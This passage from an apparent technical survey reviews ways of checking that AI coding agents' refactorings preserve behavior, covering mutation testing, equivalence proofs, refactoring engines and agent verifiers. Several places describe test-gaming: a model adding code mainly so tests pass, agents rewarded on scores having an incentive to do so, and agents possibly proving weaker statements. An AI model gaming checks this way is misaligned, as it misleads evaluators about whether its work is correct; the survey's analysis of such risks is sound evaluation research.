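In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Djajadi uses surviving mutants to decide what to refactor. Some mutants survive because tests can't easily access the code's results, for example when a calculation sits in the middle of a drawing routine. Moving the calculation into its own method lets a test check it directly.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on 12 Java classes, six from JFreeChart and six from Bukkit, a plugin interface for Minecraft servers. For each class, it chose surviving mutants, refactored the code around them, ran the existing tests, added new tests and reran PIT, the mutation testing tool. The mutation score rose for all 12 classes, by an average of 6 percentage points in JFreeChart and 48 in Bukkit, where two classes started with a score of zero.

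The larger gain is less impressive because many of the Bukkit mutants changed behavior that tests could already observe through public methods. New tests would have killed them without any refactoring. In some cases, the model added methods to the production code mainly for the tests. An agent rewarded for its mutation score would have an incentive to do the same.

In JFreeChart's `XYPlot` class, the model added a line after each drawing call to record that the call had happened. A mutant that deleted the drawing call left the recording line in place, so the new test passed although nothing had been drawn. Djajadi later had the model write tests with a fake renderer that recorded the values it received from the drawing code, which required no change to the production code.

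In a pilot run, the model also changed behavior by accident. It replaced a check for an empty drawing area with one that skipped areas that were merely too small. The method then returned early in some tests, so mutants further down that had been killed or undetected were never run. Djajadi found the change by noticing this shift in the results, but comparing the two versions directly would be a more reliable way to find such changes.

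### Mutants that no test should kill

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original code, so no test can kill them. In another of Djajadi's examples, the variable `i` always equals 2, so the original condition `i >= 1` and the mutant's condition `i > 1` are both always true. By Rice's theorem, no tool can recognize every equivalent mutant. If 4 of the 10 undetected mutants in the billing example are equivalent, the tests have killed 18 of the 36 mutants they could kill, and the score should be 50% instead of 45%.

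Mutants that a test can kill only by checking something irrelevant may do more harm. One Bukkit mutant returned a different type of empty set. Callers would normally see no difference, but a test could kill the mutant by checking the returned object's exact class. Another mutant mattered only if a certain field was `null`, which the constructor forbids. To kill it, Djajadi had to force the field to `null` through reflection, a Java feature that can bypass access rules. Tests like these would reject sound refactorings, so an evaluator who pushes for a score of 100% may wrongly accept fewer refactorings but wrongly reject more. Djajadi concludes that each surviving mutant requires a decision on whether to refactor, strengthen the tests or do nothing.

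Equivalent mutants can also be useful. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has three language models vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the reference solution. If a test fails on a mutant that the models consider equivalent, the test is probably too narrow, and another model tries to loosen it. This method depends on the vote being right, but it lets an evaluator look for tests that would wrongly reject correct solutions before any agent attempts the task.

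The running time is easier to reduce. Running a 15-minute suite on 40 mutants could take 10 hours, but the tool can skip mutants that no test reaches. For each remaining mutant, it can run only the tests that reach it and stop at the first failure. *MIST-RL* (2026), which also trains a model to write tests, runs each new test only on mutants that survived the earlier tests. If the evaluator mutates the original version, it can reuse one analysis for every rollout of the task.

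### Whether mutants resemble agents' mistakes

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which test suites that killed more mutants also tended to catch more real faults. Coverage predicted fault detection only weakly once researchers controlled for suite size. These findings are a good reason to prefer mutation scores to coverage, but they don't establish how well mutation scores predict whether a suite will catch agents' errors.

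The most direct evidence comes from bug fixing. Mohsin and colleagues trained an agent to repair bugs and to write tests that reject wrong repairs, using mutants of its own patches as examples of wrong ones. They then measured how often its tests rejected wrong code from different sources:

| Source of the wrong code | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Mutation rules used in training | 91% |
| Mutation rules kept out of training | 84% |
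| A language model kept out of training | 79% |
| Wrong repairs that other models produced while trying to fix the bug | 74% |

The tests missed 9% of the familiar mutants but 26% of the real mistakes. Part of the difference must come from practice on the familiar rules, but the tests also did worse on real mistakes than on mutants not used in training. An evaluator who relied on the mutants would have overestimated how well the tests caught real mistakes. The training still helped, since the tests had missed 38% of the real mistakes before this stage. When the researchers removed the mutants from training, the share of bugs that the agent fixed on its first attempt fell from 43.0% to 38.1%.

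Refactoring mistakes may be even less like ordinary mutants. No rule that swaps operators or deletes calls would produce the JHotDraw bug, in which a new class did not implement `Serializable`. Such rules also would not produce the mistake of updating nine callers and forgetting the tenth, or of merging two blocks of code that differ in one rare case.

Language models can write more elaborate mutants. According to *Test vs Mutant* (2026), these often break the same tests as real faults. But *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, 2026) finds that existing methods also produce many mutants that are redundant or don't compile, and that the mutants resemble real bugs only to a limited extent. In *TestSuiteBench*, a model that was not told to change the program's logic copied values from the target test. One of its mutants failed only when a configuration file contained two particular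 port numbers.

Aiming the mutants at gaps in the tests also helps. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) shows a model the existing tests before asking it for a mutant, then uses a stronger suite to check whether a mutant that passes those tests is really faulty. *SWE-ABS* does something similar for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks. GPT-5 writes plausible but wrong versions of the reference solution that pass the original tests. Whenever one also passes the tests *SWE-ABS* has added so far, a model writes a new test to reject it.

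The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, or 19.8%, and lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. Newly generated tests alone exposed at least one bad patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not run raised the number of tasks only to 198, but adding tests aimed at the surviving mutants raised it to 251. Yu and colleagues found by hand that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference solution, and they corrected those tests. With those tasks excluded, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%.

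In one of the tasks, agents had to refactor how Django, a Python web framework, passes a database password to the PostgreSQL command-line client. The new method accepts only text, so the reference solution converts the password first. The original test used a text password, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. They failed a strengthened test that used passwords of other data types.

An evaluator can also use real refactoring mistakes as mutants. Dristi and Dwyer in effect did this with their 933 behavior-changing refactorings, and the existing tests caught 78% of them. Running the same tests on ordinary mutants would show whether the mutation score predicts that detection rate. In training, rollouts that differential testing has shown to be wrong could serve as mutants for checking the tests for the same task. Mohsin and colleagues already do this for bug fixes by running each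 new test suite on wrong patches from other attempts to fix the same bug.

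## Proving that the two versions are equivalent

Recorded and generated tests run the code on particular inputs, so they can't rule out a difference on an untested input. Defenders of equivalence checking argue that only a proof can do that. An equivalence checker analyzes both versions of the code and tries to prove that they behave the same on every input in a stated range. If they don't, it looks for an input on which they differ.

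In the fee calculation from the discussion of differential testing, the two versions differed only at an amount of 1,000,000, which random inputs would almost certainly miss. An equivalence checker can find it because it treats the amount as an unknown and solves for a value that makes the two results differ.

### Turning code into a question for a solver

The checker gives both versions the same unknown inputs and the same unknown starting state. It then translates each version into a formula that relates these unknowns to everything a caller could observe. An `if` statement becomes two cases, depending on whether its condition holds. Finally, the checker uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for an input on which the observable results differ.

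If the solver finds an input for which the two versions' formulas give different results, that input is a likely counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the two versions are equivalent under the assumptions built into the formulas. The solver may also run out of time before reaching either result.

In the JMeter example, let *v* be whatever `variables.get(key)` returns. Both versions start with the same table and the same key, so *v* is the same for both. The original version returns *a* and the refactored version returns *b*:

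*a* = *v*

*b* = `""` if *v* is `null`, and *v* otherwise

The solver searches for a *v* that makes *a* and *b* different. If *v* is a string, both equal *v*. If *v* is `null`, *a* is `null` and *b* is an empty string, so the solver returns *v* = `null`. The formulas also have to cover errors, because Java throws one if the stored object isn't a string. Both versions throw it in the same cases, so it doesn't make them differ.

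The solver's answer describes a state, which a person or another program has to turn into a test. In this case, the test creates an empty `JMeterVariables` object and looks up any key. Running it on both versions confirms that they behave differently. This confirmation is needed because a solver can also return a state that no sequence of calls could produce, such as a field holding `null` when the constructor forbids it.

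If the agent had added only the variable `val`, without the check for `null`, *b* would equal *v*. The solver would then search for a *v* that differs from itself. No such value exists, so the two versions would be equivalent.

The next pair, written for illustration, is less obvious. An employee earns 10 an hour, or 15 for each hour beyond 40.

```java
// original version
int pay(int hours) {
    if (hours > 40) {
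        return 400 + (hours - 40) * 15;
    }
    return hours * 10;
}

// refactored version
int pay(int hours) {
    int overtime = Math.max(hours - 40, 0);
    return hours * 10 + overtime * 5;
}
```

Let *h* be the number of hours. If *h* is above 40, the original returns 400 + 15(*h* − 40), which is 15*h* − 200. The refactored version returns 10*h* + 5(*h* − 40), which is also 15*h* − 200. If *h* is 40 or less, overtime is 0 and both return 10*h*. In ordinary arithmetic, these two cases prove the versions equivalent for every whole number.

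Java's arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic, though, because an `int` has only 32 bits, and a result that is too small wraps around to a large positive number. A solver that models this would find a counterexample such as −2,147,483,648 hours, the smallest possible `int`. Subtracting 40 wraps around, so the refactored version pays overtime and returns 2,147,483,448, while the original returns 0. Only 40 of the 4.3 billion possible inputs have this problem, and all of them are negative, so no counterexample remains once the evaluator adds the assumption that hours can't be negative.

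That assumption is reasonable for a payroll program, but somebody has to make it, and a careless assumption can hide a real change. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, argue that the specification of a comparison must not change once a disagreement appears. Their specification covers the permitted inputs, the observable behavior and the assumptions about the program's surroundings.

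### Loops and unchanged functions

A loop that may run any number of times can't simply be expanded into a fixed list of cases. One solution is to write out its body a set number of times, say eight, and prove equivalence for inputs on which the loop finishes within eight passes. Such a proof would miss a refactored loop that skips every tenth record. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) notes that Alive2, which checks optimizations in the compiler framework LLVM, bounds loops this way.

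A proof that covers any number of loop passes needs an invariant, here a relation between the two versions' variables that holds every time both versions reach the top of their loops. The proof shows that the relation holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it guarantees equal results when the loops end.

Finding the invariant is often the hard part. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a loop draws a row of pixels and has to reset two variables, `x` and `y`, to 0 for each pixel. The original version resets them at the end of a pixel if another follows, and the optimized version resets them at the start of the next. Between pixels, the variables can therefore differ across the versions. In one run, they are 0 and 0 in the original and 5 and 0 in the optimized version, so the obvious invariant, that `x` and `y` always match, fails.

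A correct invariant needs three cases. Before the first pixel, both versions hold zeros. Between pixels, only the original must hold zeros, because the optimized version is about to reset. After the last pixel, the two versions agree. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but its written explanation relied on a false invariant.

Some proof methods show only that two versions give the same result whenever both finish. A refactored version that runs forever would pass such a check, so an evaluator should also require proof that the two versions finish on exactly the same inputs.

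Translating a whole program into formulas is usually impractical, but a refactoring leaves most functions unchanged. If both versions call one of these functions, the checker can omit its body and assume only that equal arguments and equal state give equal results. The JMeter proof did this with `variables.get`. Regression verification, a family of methods for comparing successive versions of a program, uses such matching functions.

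This shortcut can cause false alarms. Suppose an agent replaces `abs(x)` with `abs(-x)`. The two calls always return the same value, but because their arguments differ, the checker can't prove this without the body of `abs`, so it has to put the body back. The shortcut also requires everything the function calls or reads to be unchanged. In the SafeRefactor example, nobody edited the method `m`, but its result changed from 10 to 20 because another method had moved.

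### Checking each edit instead of the tool that made it

Compilers must also rewrite programs without changing what they do. Compiler developers can try to prove the compiler correct for every possible program, or use translation validation, which compares each compiled program with its source. Translation validation suits coding agents better because nobody knows how to prove that a language model always refactors correctly, but a checker can compare the code before and after each edit.

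It is feasible to prove a code-transforming tool correct when the tool is conventional software. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a correctness proof for one stage of a compiler. That stage names intermediate results, much as the refactoring "introduce explaining variable" does. The researchers gave guidance and reviewed the work but did not write the formal proofs. Because the proof is about the transformation, nobody has to repeat it for each program.

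Mandiga and Li (2026) checked refactorings one edit at a time in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* They applied five mechanical refactorings to 185 small programs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They then tried to prove that the old and new programs give the same output for every input, using a fixed list of proof techniques and no language model.

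| Refactoring | Attempts | Proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the result before returning it | 181 | 180 |
| Moving the whole body into a helper function | 179 | 178 |
| Inverting a condition and swapping its branches | 32 | 32 |
| Moving one branch into a helper function | 18 | 18 |
| Swapping operands, as in *a* + *b* to *b* + *a* | 122 | 50 |

Nearly all the unproved swaps were in recursive code, which often needs a proof by induction that the fixed techniques couldn't construct. Those swaps may well be correct, but a check that required a proof would reject them.

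Mandiga and Li mainly studied another kind of proof, which shows that a program meets its specification. They kept each proof fixed while refactoring the program. When code moved into a helper function, the reference proofs still worked for an average of only 4.3% of a program's refactored versions. Most failures were superficial, and changing one name fixed 51 of the 54 failures eligible for this repair. Existing proofs can therefore wrongly reject refactorings for the same reason narrow tests do. An evaluator whose project has such proofs could let the agent repair them, provided the agent can't change the specification.

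### Equivalence proofs by language models

Models can now supply the invariants and steps that fixed techniques lack. Wang and colleagues gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages designed for the study. One language used unfamiliar symbols for ordinary operations, and the other also reversed the conditions of `if` statements and loops, so the models could not rely on patterns learned from familiar languages.

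In each proof, the model divided the two programs into matching fragments and stated what was true before and after each pair. A checker verified the individual steps and how they fitted together. The model could leave some claims unproved for a solver called cvc5 to test.

The checker accepted 56.4% of first attempts, and 79.7% passed when models could revise their proofs using its error messages. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 94% on the first attempt, while Opus 5.5 improved from 54.5% to 97.5% with feedback. Some models relied heavily on the solver. On the 146 tasks where both Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna succeeded, the claims left to the solver covered 6.6% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 76.6% in Luna's. This doesn't matter to an evaluator, because a claim validated by the solver counts as much as one the model proves itself.

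The results are narrow, however. The programs were small, the solver checked loops only up to a bounded number of iterations, and all 200 pairs were equivalent. Nobody tested how agents behave when their own refactoring is wrong and the honest response is to give up on the proof.

An agent might try to prove something easier than equivalence, so the evaluator should write the statement to be proved and take the original version from a copy that the agent can't edit. Mandiga and Li also exclude Lean's placeholders for missing proofs and any new axioms, since an axiom could assume the conclusion. They had Lean list the axioms behind all 458 equivalence proofs and found only standard ones.

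### Partial results on eight million lines of COBOL

*Understanding Large-scale Codebase Refactoring through Semantic-aware Differencing* describes a tool with a more modest goal, applied at industrial scale. A company restructures machine-generated COBOL into code that people can maintain. In the case studied, this reduced 3,014 files from about 8.1 million lines to 5.2 million. Clients wanted evidence that the programs still worked, but industrial test suites are often thin or missing.

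The tool turns each version into a graph of its branches, jumps, loops and database queries. It then follows both graphs together and checks that every labeled step in one has a match in the other. It ignores almost all other statements, because only 17 of the company's 140 refactoring rules affect them directly, and those 17 make simple changes.

The graphs matched completely for only 139 files, or 4.6%. Some mismatches were harmless, such as a jump to an empty paragraph that the refactoring had deleted, so the tool can skip up to 20 unmatched steps and look for a match further on. It colors the skipped steps orange, for "unsure", so people can inspect and test those parts. With skipping, it reached the end of 902 files, or 29.9%.

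Neither figure counts full proofs of equivalence. The skipped steps may or may not have preserved behavior, and even a perfect match shows only that the control flow is the same. If a refactoring changed `ADD 1 TO TOTAL` to `ADD 2 TO TOTAL`, the graphs would still match. That risk may be acceptable when the refactoring follows a known set of rules that rarely touch such statements, but a coding agent can change any part of the code.

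The color-coded map of unmatched parts would still be useful for checking agents' work, because it shows testers where to concentrate. The researchers recommend their tool for this purpose, not as a reason to trust the new code blindly. In one case, the tool couldn't match a condition that the refactoring had reordered from `A = 0 OR B = 0` to `B = 0 OR A = 0`, and the researchers advised the company to preserve the original order in future.

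### What blocks a proof for a whole repository

Formal methods need accurate models of libraries and side effects, and a manageable number of paths through the code. Kachroo and colleagues point out that real projects often don't meet these conditions.

Library calls are easy to handle if both versions make them in the same way, because the checker can treat them as unchanged functions. But many refactorings replace a project's own code with a library call. The checker then needs a description of what the library does, and an error in that description makes the proof wrong. Kachroo and colleagues give an example with two programs that add up the digits after the decimal point, one using long division and the other the computer's built-in floating-point division. For the first 16 digits of 10/3, the long-division program returns 48 and the other returns 50, because floating-point division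 rounds the last digit. A checker that treated the division as exact could miss the difference.

Input and output involve things outside the program. Suppose the original code reads a settings file twice, and an agent changes it to read the file once and reuse the result. The two versions behave the same only if nothing else edits the file between the original's two reads. A proof of equivalence must either assume this condition or prove it.

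Concurrency greatly increases the number of cases. Two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a proof has to cover every one that could affect the result.

Dynamic languages such as Python make it less certain what each line means. `a + b` adds two numbers but joins two strings, so changing it to `b + a` is safe for numbers and wrong for most strings. Lean's checker has the types in advance, but a Python checker may not. A Python program can also build a function's name while running and then call that function, so a checker can't always identify which code a rename will break.

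Many repositories contain some plain calculation that a checker can handle, such as pricing rules or date conversions. An evaluator can prove those parts equivalent and test the rest. Better models will probably increase the amount of code that can be proved equivalent by finding harder invariants. They will help less with code that depends on a server or closed-source library whose behavior isn't known precisely enough to describe.

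### Allowing only refactorings with checked preconditions

An evaluator can limit the agent to the standard refactorings that an editor such as Eclipse or IntelliJ IDEA can carry out, instead of analyzing whatever code the agent writes. The editor's refactoring engine first checks preconditions, for example that a class doesn't already have a method with the new name, and blocks the refactoring or gives a warning if a check fails. If every step preserves behavior, so does any sequence of steps.

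The restriction would have prevented the JMeter mistake. An engine that introduces an explaining variable adds only `val`, so it would never have inserted the check for `null`. An engine also updates the callers it can find, so it is less likely than an agent to miss one. But agents could make only the changes the engine supports. Merging two similar but not identical functions, for instance, usually takes some free editing.

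The guarantee also depends on the preconditions, and engine developers usually write these informally. Soares and Gheyi explain why they are hard to get right. Java's rules on inheritance and access may be simple separately, but they interact in ways that are hard to foresee, and a proof for the whole language is difficult. They give this example:

```java
class A {
    int k() { return 1; }
}
class B extends A {
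    int k() { return 2; }
    int m() { return super.k(); }
    public int test() { return m(); }
}
```

Here `super.k()` calls the version of `k` in class `A`, so `test` returns 1. When Eclipse 3.7 moved `m` up into `A`, it changed `super.k()` to `this.k()`. For an object of class `B`, that call runs `B`'s `k`, so `test` now returns 2. A research engine that used formal techniques to make refactorings safer had the same bug.

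Soares and Gheyi tested 29 refactorings by checking 153,444 transformations of generated programs, with SafeRefactor as the oracle. They traced the failures to 63 bugs that changed behavior and 57 that caused compilation errors. The generated programs were tiny, with a single return statement in each method, so refactoring engines can fail even on very simple code. But the generator tried every combination of features within its limits, including ones few people would write, so the failure rate in normal use should be lower.

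The successors to those engines have bugs too. Wang, Xu and Tan (2025), in *Testing Refactoring Engine via Historical Bug Report driven LLM*, used a language model to write variations on programs from past bug reports. They found 18 new bugs in recent versions of Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA. When the paper appeared, the developers had confirmed seven and fixed three. At least one of the 18 would show up in any build, because it leaves code that doesn't compile rather than silently changing its behavior.

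Some tools deliberately leave certain conditions for the developer to check. *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods* (2026) describes operations that move statements from one method to another. The tool checks several conditions automatically but leaves side effects and their order to the developer. In a case study of a single project, the Java library commons-cli, only 26.8% of the results of one operation passed the tests. Apart from compile errors and limitations of the implementation, every behavior change came from side effects, such as two additions to the same list whose order changed. An unattended agent would have no developer to check for these effects.

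An evaluator who uses an engine should therefore still test its output. This need not take much effort, since *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) found that small, direct tests could expose the faulty refactorings in its dataset.

### When a model only gives its opinion

An evaluator can also show a language model both versions and ask whether they behave the same. This is quick, works in any language and doesn't require running the code. However, a yes from the model is a prediction, even if it comes with a convincing explanation. In the proof experiment by Wang, Miltner and Chen, the models also judged individual claims. Their judgments matched the solver's on 98.8% of the claims, but they accepted 27 of the 411 that the solver refuted.

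Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, tested such opinions with a benchmark called CETBench. They took pairs of solutions to programming-contest problems and applied up to five small edits to each pair. For example, inverting a condition and swapping its two branches is harmless, but inverting the condition alone breaks the program.

When the two programs began as identical copies, GPT-5.1 missed 7% of the breaking changes and wrongly rejected 9.5% of the harmless ones. When they began as different solutions to the same problem, it recognized only 54.8% of the pairs as equivalent after harmless edits. If used to check refactoring, it would have rejected many correct rewrites of whole algorithms.

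That last figure may understate GPT-5.1's performance, because solutions that pass a contest's tests are not always equivalent. Kachroo and colleagues examined 1,200 pairs from three categories of EquiBench, another benchmark built partly from contest solutions. The results from their system, FEAGENT, differed from the published labels for 230 pairs, and running the programs confirmed that the two versions behaved differently in 216 of them. All 216 came from two of the categories, where they make up more than half of the 400 pairs labeled equivalent.

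In FEAGENT, one component proposes inputs that might expose a difference between the two versions, and separate models each predict what one version would do without seeing the other. Fixed rules then compare the predictions and return "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear". Kachroo and colleagues ran FEAGENT on 331 bug fixes that had passed their tests. It flagged 109 as behaving differently from the reference fix, and running the code confirmed 94 of them. They describe the system as an audit layer between testing and formal verification, and don't claim that it proves equivalence. They have not yet audited the fixes that FEAGENT didn't flag, so they don't know how often it wrongly accepts a fix.

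Some models now get nearly perfect scores on simpler benchmarks. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-235B gave the right verdict on 99.69% of 4,500 pairs of short Python programs. But every behavior-changing edit in the benchmark makes at least one of the program's tests fail, so the score doesn't show how well the model finds changes that tests miss. A correct verdict can also rest on poor reasoning. Mistral-Small-24B was right about equivalence 94.71% of the time, but when the two programs behaved differently, it identified the responsible edit in only 54.44% of cases.

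A model's opinion is even weaker evidence when the model sees only part of the code. In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026), the model judges a refactoring from its diff, the list of changed lines. The prompt had to clarify what the model should assume about renames outside the diff. If an agent renames a function but forgets to update a caller in another file, that caller doesn't appear in the diff.

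A model's opinion on whether the two versions are equivalent is most useful when it predicts a difference on a specific input, because the evaluator can then run both versions on that input to check.

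## Whether a search for differences can be thorough enough

Proofs rarely cover a whole repository, so an evaluator usually has to accept some refactorings because a search for counterexamples found none. Defenders of searching consider that good enough if someone seriously tried to find one. Critics reply that the searcher may simply have been too weak to find one. The most direct evidence comes from a benchmark in which coding agents did the searching.

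### Twenty migrations and six verifiers

*SWE Refactor Bench*, published in August 2026, has 20 migration tasks, in which an agent must move a whole open-source project to a different technology without changing its behavior. Seven tasks change the programming language, for example by rewriting the compression library zlib from C to Java. Seven replace the framework that an application depends on, three move a program to another host environment, and three replace the tools that build and package it. The projects range from about 800 to 358,000 lines of code, and the agent gets 6 to 30 hours for each task.

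The researchers tested eight models at various levels of reasoning effort, 26 configurations in all. Each configuration attempted every task once, for 520 runs. The agents could build and run the original project as often as they liked, but they had no network access and could not see the evaluation's tests.

A judge model first audited each submission, because an unchanged one would pass any behavioral test. The model answered questions about each repository, such as whether the build still compiled any C, and had to cite evidence for every failure. It answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted. Two software engineering researchers independently assessed 156 of the runs and agreed with the judge on 140. In 14 of the other 16, the judge had been too strict.

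The next check used 130,118 characterization tests, which the researchers had recorded by running the original projects. A submission had to pass every test for its task. Of the 340 submissions that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of their tests, but only 26% passed them all, and 18 submissions failed exactly one. When migrating a web application from Vue to React, four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 tests and failed the same one, because the home page's address no longer ended in `/#/`. That change would break visitors' bookmarks and shared links.

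Six coding agents, called verifiers, then looked for differences that the recorded tests had missed. Each had the source code of both versions and up to an hour. Five had an assigned area, such as a library's public functions or a server's web addresses, and the sixth could look anywhere. To reject a submission, a verifier had to hand in a test that passed on the original and failed on the submission, and the result had to repeat three times. The rules also barred tests that merely detect which version they are running on, because such tests would meet the other conditions without revealing anything about the migration.

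| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit | 180 |
| Passed the audit but failed at least one recorded test | 252 |
| Passed both, but a verifier found a counterexample | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |

Of the 180 runs that failed the audit, 30 had passed every recorded test.

The verifiers found counterexamples to 60 of the 88 submissions that reached them (68%), in a median time of 17 minutes. Unsuccessful searches lasted a median of 32.8 minutes, well short of the one-hour limit. Most unsuccessful verifiers apparently stopped because they had run out of ideas, so a longer limit alone would probably not have changed the results much.

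### Two differences that nobody had recorded

ChartMuseum is a server that stores software packages. Its migration replaced the web framework Gin with another called chi. Clients can upload a package either in a web form or as raw data, and the server tells the two apart by the request's `Content-Type` header. The original version cuts this header off at the first space or semicolon, but the migrated version cuts it off only at a semicolon. Here is a header, written for illustration, that would separate them:

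```
Content-Type: multipart/form-data ; boundary=x
```

Gin cuts the text at the space before the semicolon, so the original reads `multipart/form-data` and treats the upload as a form. The migrated version keeps the space, so the text doesn't match and the upload goes to the code for raw data. Whoever wrote the recorded tests didn't know that Gin cuts at a space.

In the other example, agents rewrote go-yaml, a library that reads configuration files, from Go to Zig. The original uses Go's standard library to recognize dates and times, and that library accepts either a comma or a point before fractions of a second. The original therefore reads `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a timestamp, while the Zig version treats it as ordinary text.

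Random inputs would rarely have a space or a comma in the right place. An agent that reads both versions can notice that one splits the header on two characters and the other on only one, then write a request that exploits the difference. This is the main advantage of using agents to search. It also means the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to them, because that bound assumes random draws and an agent's tests are deliberate guesses.

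### What made some verifiers more thorough

Two of the six verifiers ran on Claude Opus 5, and they broke 49 and 47 of the 88 submissions. The four that ran on other models each broke between 19 and 23. Together, those four broke 42, fewer than either Opus verifier broke alone, so the panel would have accepted 46 submissions instead of 28 without the Opus verifiers.

The assigned areas could explain part of this gap, because the verifiers did not swap areas. The researchers argue that the choice of model matters far more. The two Opus verifiers worked at different effort levels, and one had an assigned area while the other could look anywhere, yet their results differed by only 2.3 percentage points. This evidence is fairly convincing, although rotating the areas among the models would have settled the question.

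Adding more verifiers of the same strength would probably help much less. Suppose each verifier's success on a submission had been independent of the others'. The share of submissions that survived all six would then have been

0.443 × 0.466 × 0.739 × 0.750 × 0.773 × 0.784 ≈ 0.07

or about 6 of the 88. In fact 28 survived, so the verifiers mostly broke the same submissions. Some of the 28 may have had no differences to find, or the verifiers may all have been bad at finding the same kinds of difference. The numbers fit either explanation.

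Only 11 of the 60 rejections depended on a single verifier, so removing one verifier at random would have let through about two more submissions on average. A seventh verifier of similar ability would probably have rejected no more than one or two of the 28 remaining submissions. A much stronger one might reject many more, since the Opus verifiers rejected 18 submissions that had got past the other four.

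Opus 5 also produced the best submissions. The Opus verifiers broke 40.8% of the submissions by Opus and 65.0% of the rest, most likely because the Opus submissions were harder to break rather than because the verifiers tested them less thoroughly. The other verifiers also broke a smaller share of the Opus submissions, 17.1% compared with 29.1% of the rest.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April planted 46 faults in three services. They compared tests from the agent that built the software with tests from a verifier that started in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation. The fresh verifier detected more of the faults, though a few of its tests expected the wrong result. Using a verifier from a different AI company did not improve detection. An evaluator should therefore care more about how capable the searcher is, and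 whether it works separately from the agent under test, than about which company made it.

Whether a refactoring is accepted depends on how good the searcher is at finding differences. *SWE Refactor Bench* describes an accepted submission as one that "survived the strongest adversaries we could field", and expects the same 20 tasks to become harder to pass as models improve. This is fine if the aim is to find bugs, but an evaluator who wants to compare this year's agents with last year's has to keep the same verifiers or run the new ones on the old submissions too.

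### Why 68% is not a rate for ordinary refactorings

Migrations between languages carry a risk that most refactorings don't, so the finding that two-thirds changed behavior despite passing a large test suite may not hold for refactorings in general. ChartMuseum's treatment of the space came from its web framework, and go-yaml's treatment of the comma came from Go's standard library. The agents had to replace both, so they had to reproduce behavior that appears nowhere in the projects' own code. A refactoring within one language normally keeps calling the same framework and libraries, so it preserves their quirks even if nobody knows about them.

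The 88 submissions are also an uneven sample, because 61 of them came from four of the 20 tasks. In one of those tasks, agents changed the build tool of Gson, a Java library, and the verifiers found differences in all 13 submissions that reached them. In another, agents replaced the request-routing library in an upload server of only 803 lines, and the verifiers found no differences in 9 of 13 submissions. For build-tool migrations, the comparison includes the packages that the build produces, which most refactorings never touch.

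The task most like an ordinary refactoring is probably JSONata's move from JavaScript to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type declarations. All three submissions that reached the verifiers survived. Three is far too few to estimate a survival rate, but the result is weak evidence that the type of task matters a lot.

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* studied the other extreme, short exercises, and found that at least 7% of the refactorings that passed the existing tests had changed behavior. It searched with generated inputs instead of agents that could read the code, so it may have missed more changes. Neither study measured the rate for agents that refactor a real repository in place.

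### Aiming generated tests at the change

Two tools from July 2026 use far less than six agent-hours of searching per submission by targeting a modest number of tests at the edited code.

*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) describes a Python tool that starts from each changed function and follows the calls backward to functions that a user of the project can call. A language model receives the edit and instructions for calling those functions, and writes tests meant to give different results before and after the edit. The tool reruns every test on both versions and drops any whose result varies between runs on the same version. It then compares the two versions' outputs and types of error.

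DiffTestGen next measures what Hu and colleagues call union coverage, which counts changed lines in both versions:

union coverage = (changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new version) / (all changed lines in both versions)

If some changed lines have not run, the model gets the source code with those lines marked, along with the earlier test that came closest to them. The process stops when coverage reaches 100% or no longer rises.

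JMeter's `get` shows why it helps to count changed lines in both versions. The original has one changed line that can run, and the refactored version has four. A test that looks up a stored key runs the original's one line and three of the refactored version's four, so its union coverage is 4/5, or 80%. Only a lookup of a missing key runs the remaining line, `return "";`, and that lookup exposes the change in behavior. The same measure might not help with ChartMuseum, because an ordinary header could run every changed line and the tool would stop without trying an extra space.

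Hu and colleagues ran DiffTestGen on 463 pull requests from four Python projects, including pandas and SciPy, and found a behavioral difference in 78% of them. On 439 of the pull requests, they compared it directly with Testora, an earlier tool that lacks call tracing and coverage feedback. DiffTestGen found differences in 350 and Testora in 251. Even when Testora generated 4.45 times as many tests as DiffTestGen, it found differences in only 277. With call tracing but no coverage feedback, DiffTestGen found differences in 330. DiffTestGen took about 16 minutes and cost 4 cents per pull request.

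The 78% doesn't measure how often the tools catch faulty refactorings, because most of the pull requests were supposed to change behavior and nobody established how many of the others changed it. The 69 pull requests where no tool found a difference were largely refactorings, type annotations and similar work, so there may have been no difference to find.

Intended changes also make false alarms hard to count. Hu and colleagues examined the 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen found a difference. A model compared a sample of the differences with the developers' descriptions and flagged seven pull requests as containing an unintended change. On inspection, five contained real bugs and two were false alarms.

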